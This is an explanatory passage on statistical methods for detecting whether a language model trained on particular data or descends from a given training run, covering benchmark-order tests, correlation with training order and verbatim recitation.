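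*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applies the test to multilingual benchmarks and reports contamination in every open model it examined except the base version of Gemma. Two of the flagged benchmarks may not be in random order, because XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph and XRiSAWOZ consists of conversations. Their order could have caused positive results, though the negative result for Gemma is some evidence that it didn't.

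### The order of the training run

Developers also shuffle their own training data. Models retain more of what they saw recently, so a model's probabilities correlate weakly with the shuffled order. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for this by computing, over a sample of training sequences, the rank correlation between the model's log-probability for each sequence and that sequence's position in the training run. If the tested model is independent of that run, the expected correlation is zero.

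The measured correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of ρ over n sequences is about ρ√n standard errors from zero. With a million sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is therefore ten standard errors from zero, even though it explains only a ten-thousandth of the variation. Subtracting an independent model's log-probabilities cut the amount of text needed to about a tenth.

This test requires the training order, which is public for open models such as Pythia and OLMo but otherwise known only to the developer. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia pages, so that others can check the result.

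The test shows that a model descends from a particular training run, so it can help a developer who suspects a competitor of reusing its model. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test doesn't show that a given text was in the data, so it can't help a novelist who suspects a developer of using a book. A Pythia model trained on the original Pile had almost no correlation with the order of the deduplicated version, although the two contain much of the same text.

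### Verbatim recitation

Recitation doesn't need a random draw, because a long passage has so many possible endings that a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible endings

If each of 50 tokens had only two equally plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible endings, and a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in a trillion of a false match. This argument is rough because real endings aren't equally likely. It fails for licences, number sequences and other text that a model can work out, and when the prompt gives away the ending. Models can also complete passages that were deleted from their training data if near-copies remain, so recitation is better evidence that a model trained on the wording than that it trained on a particular file.
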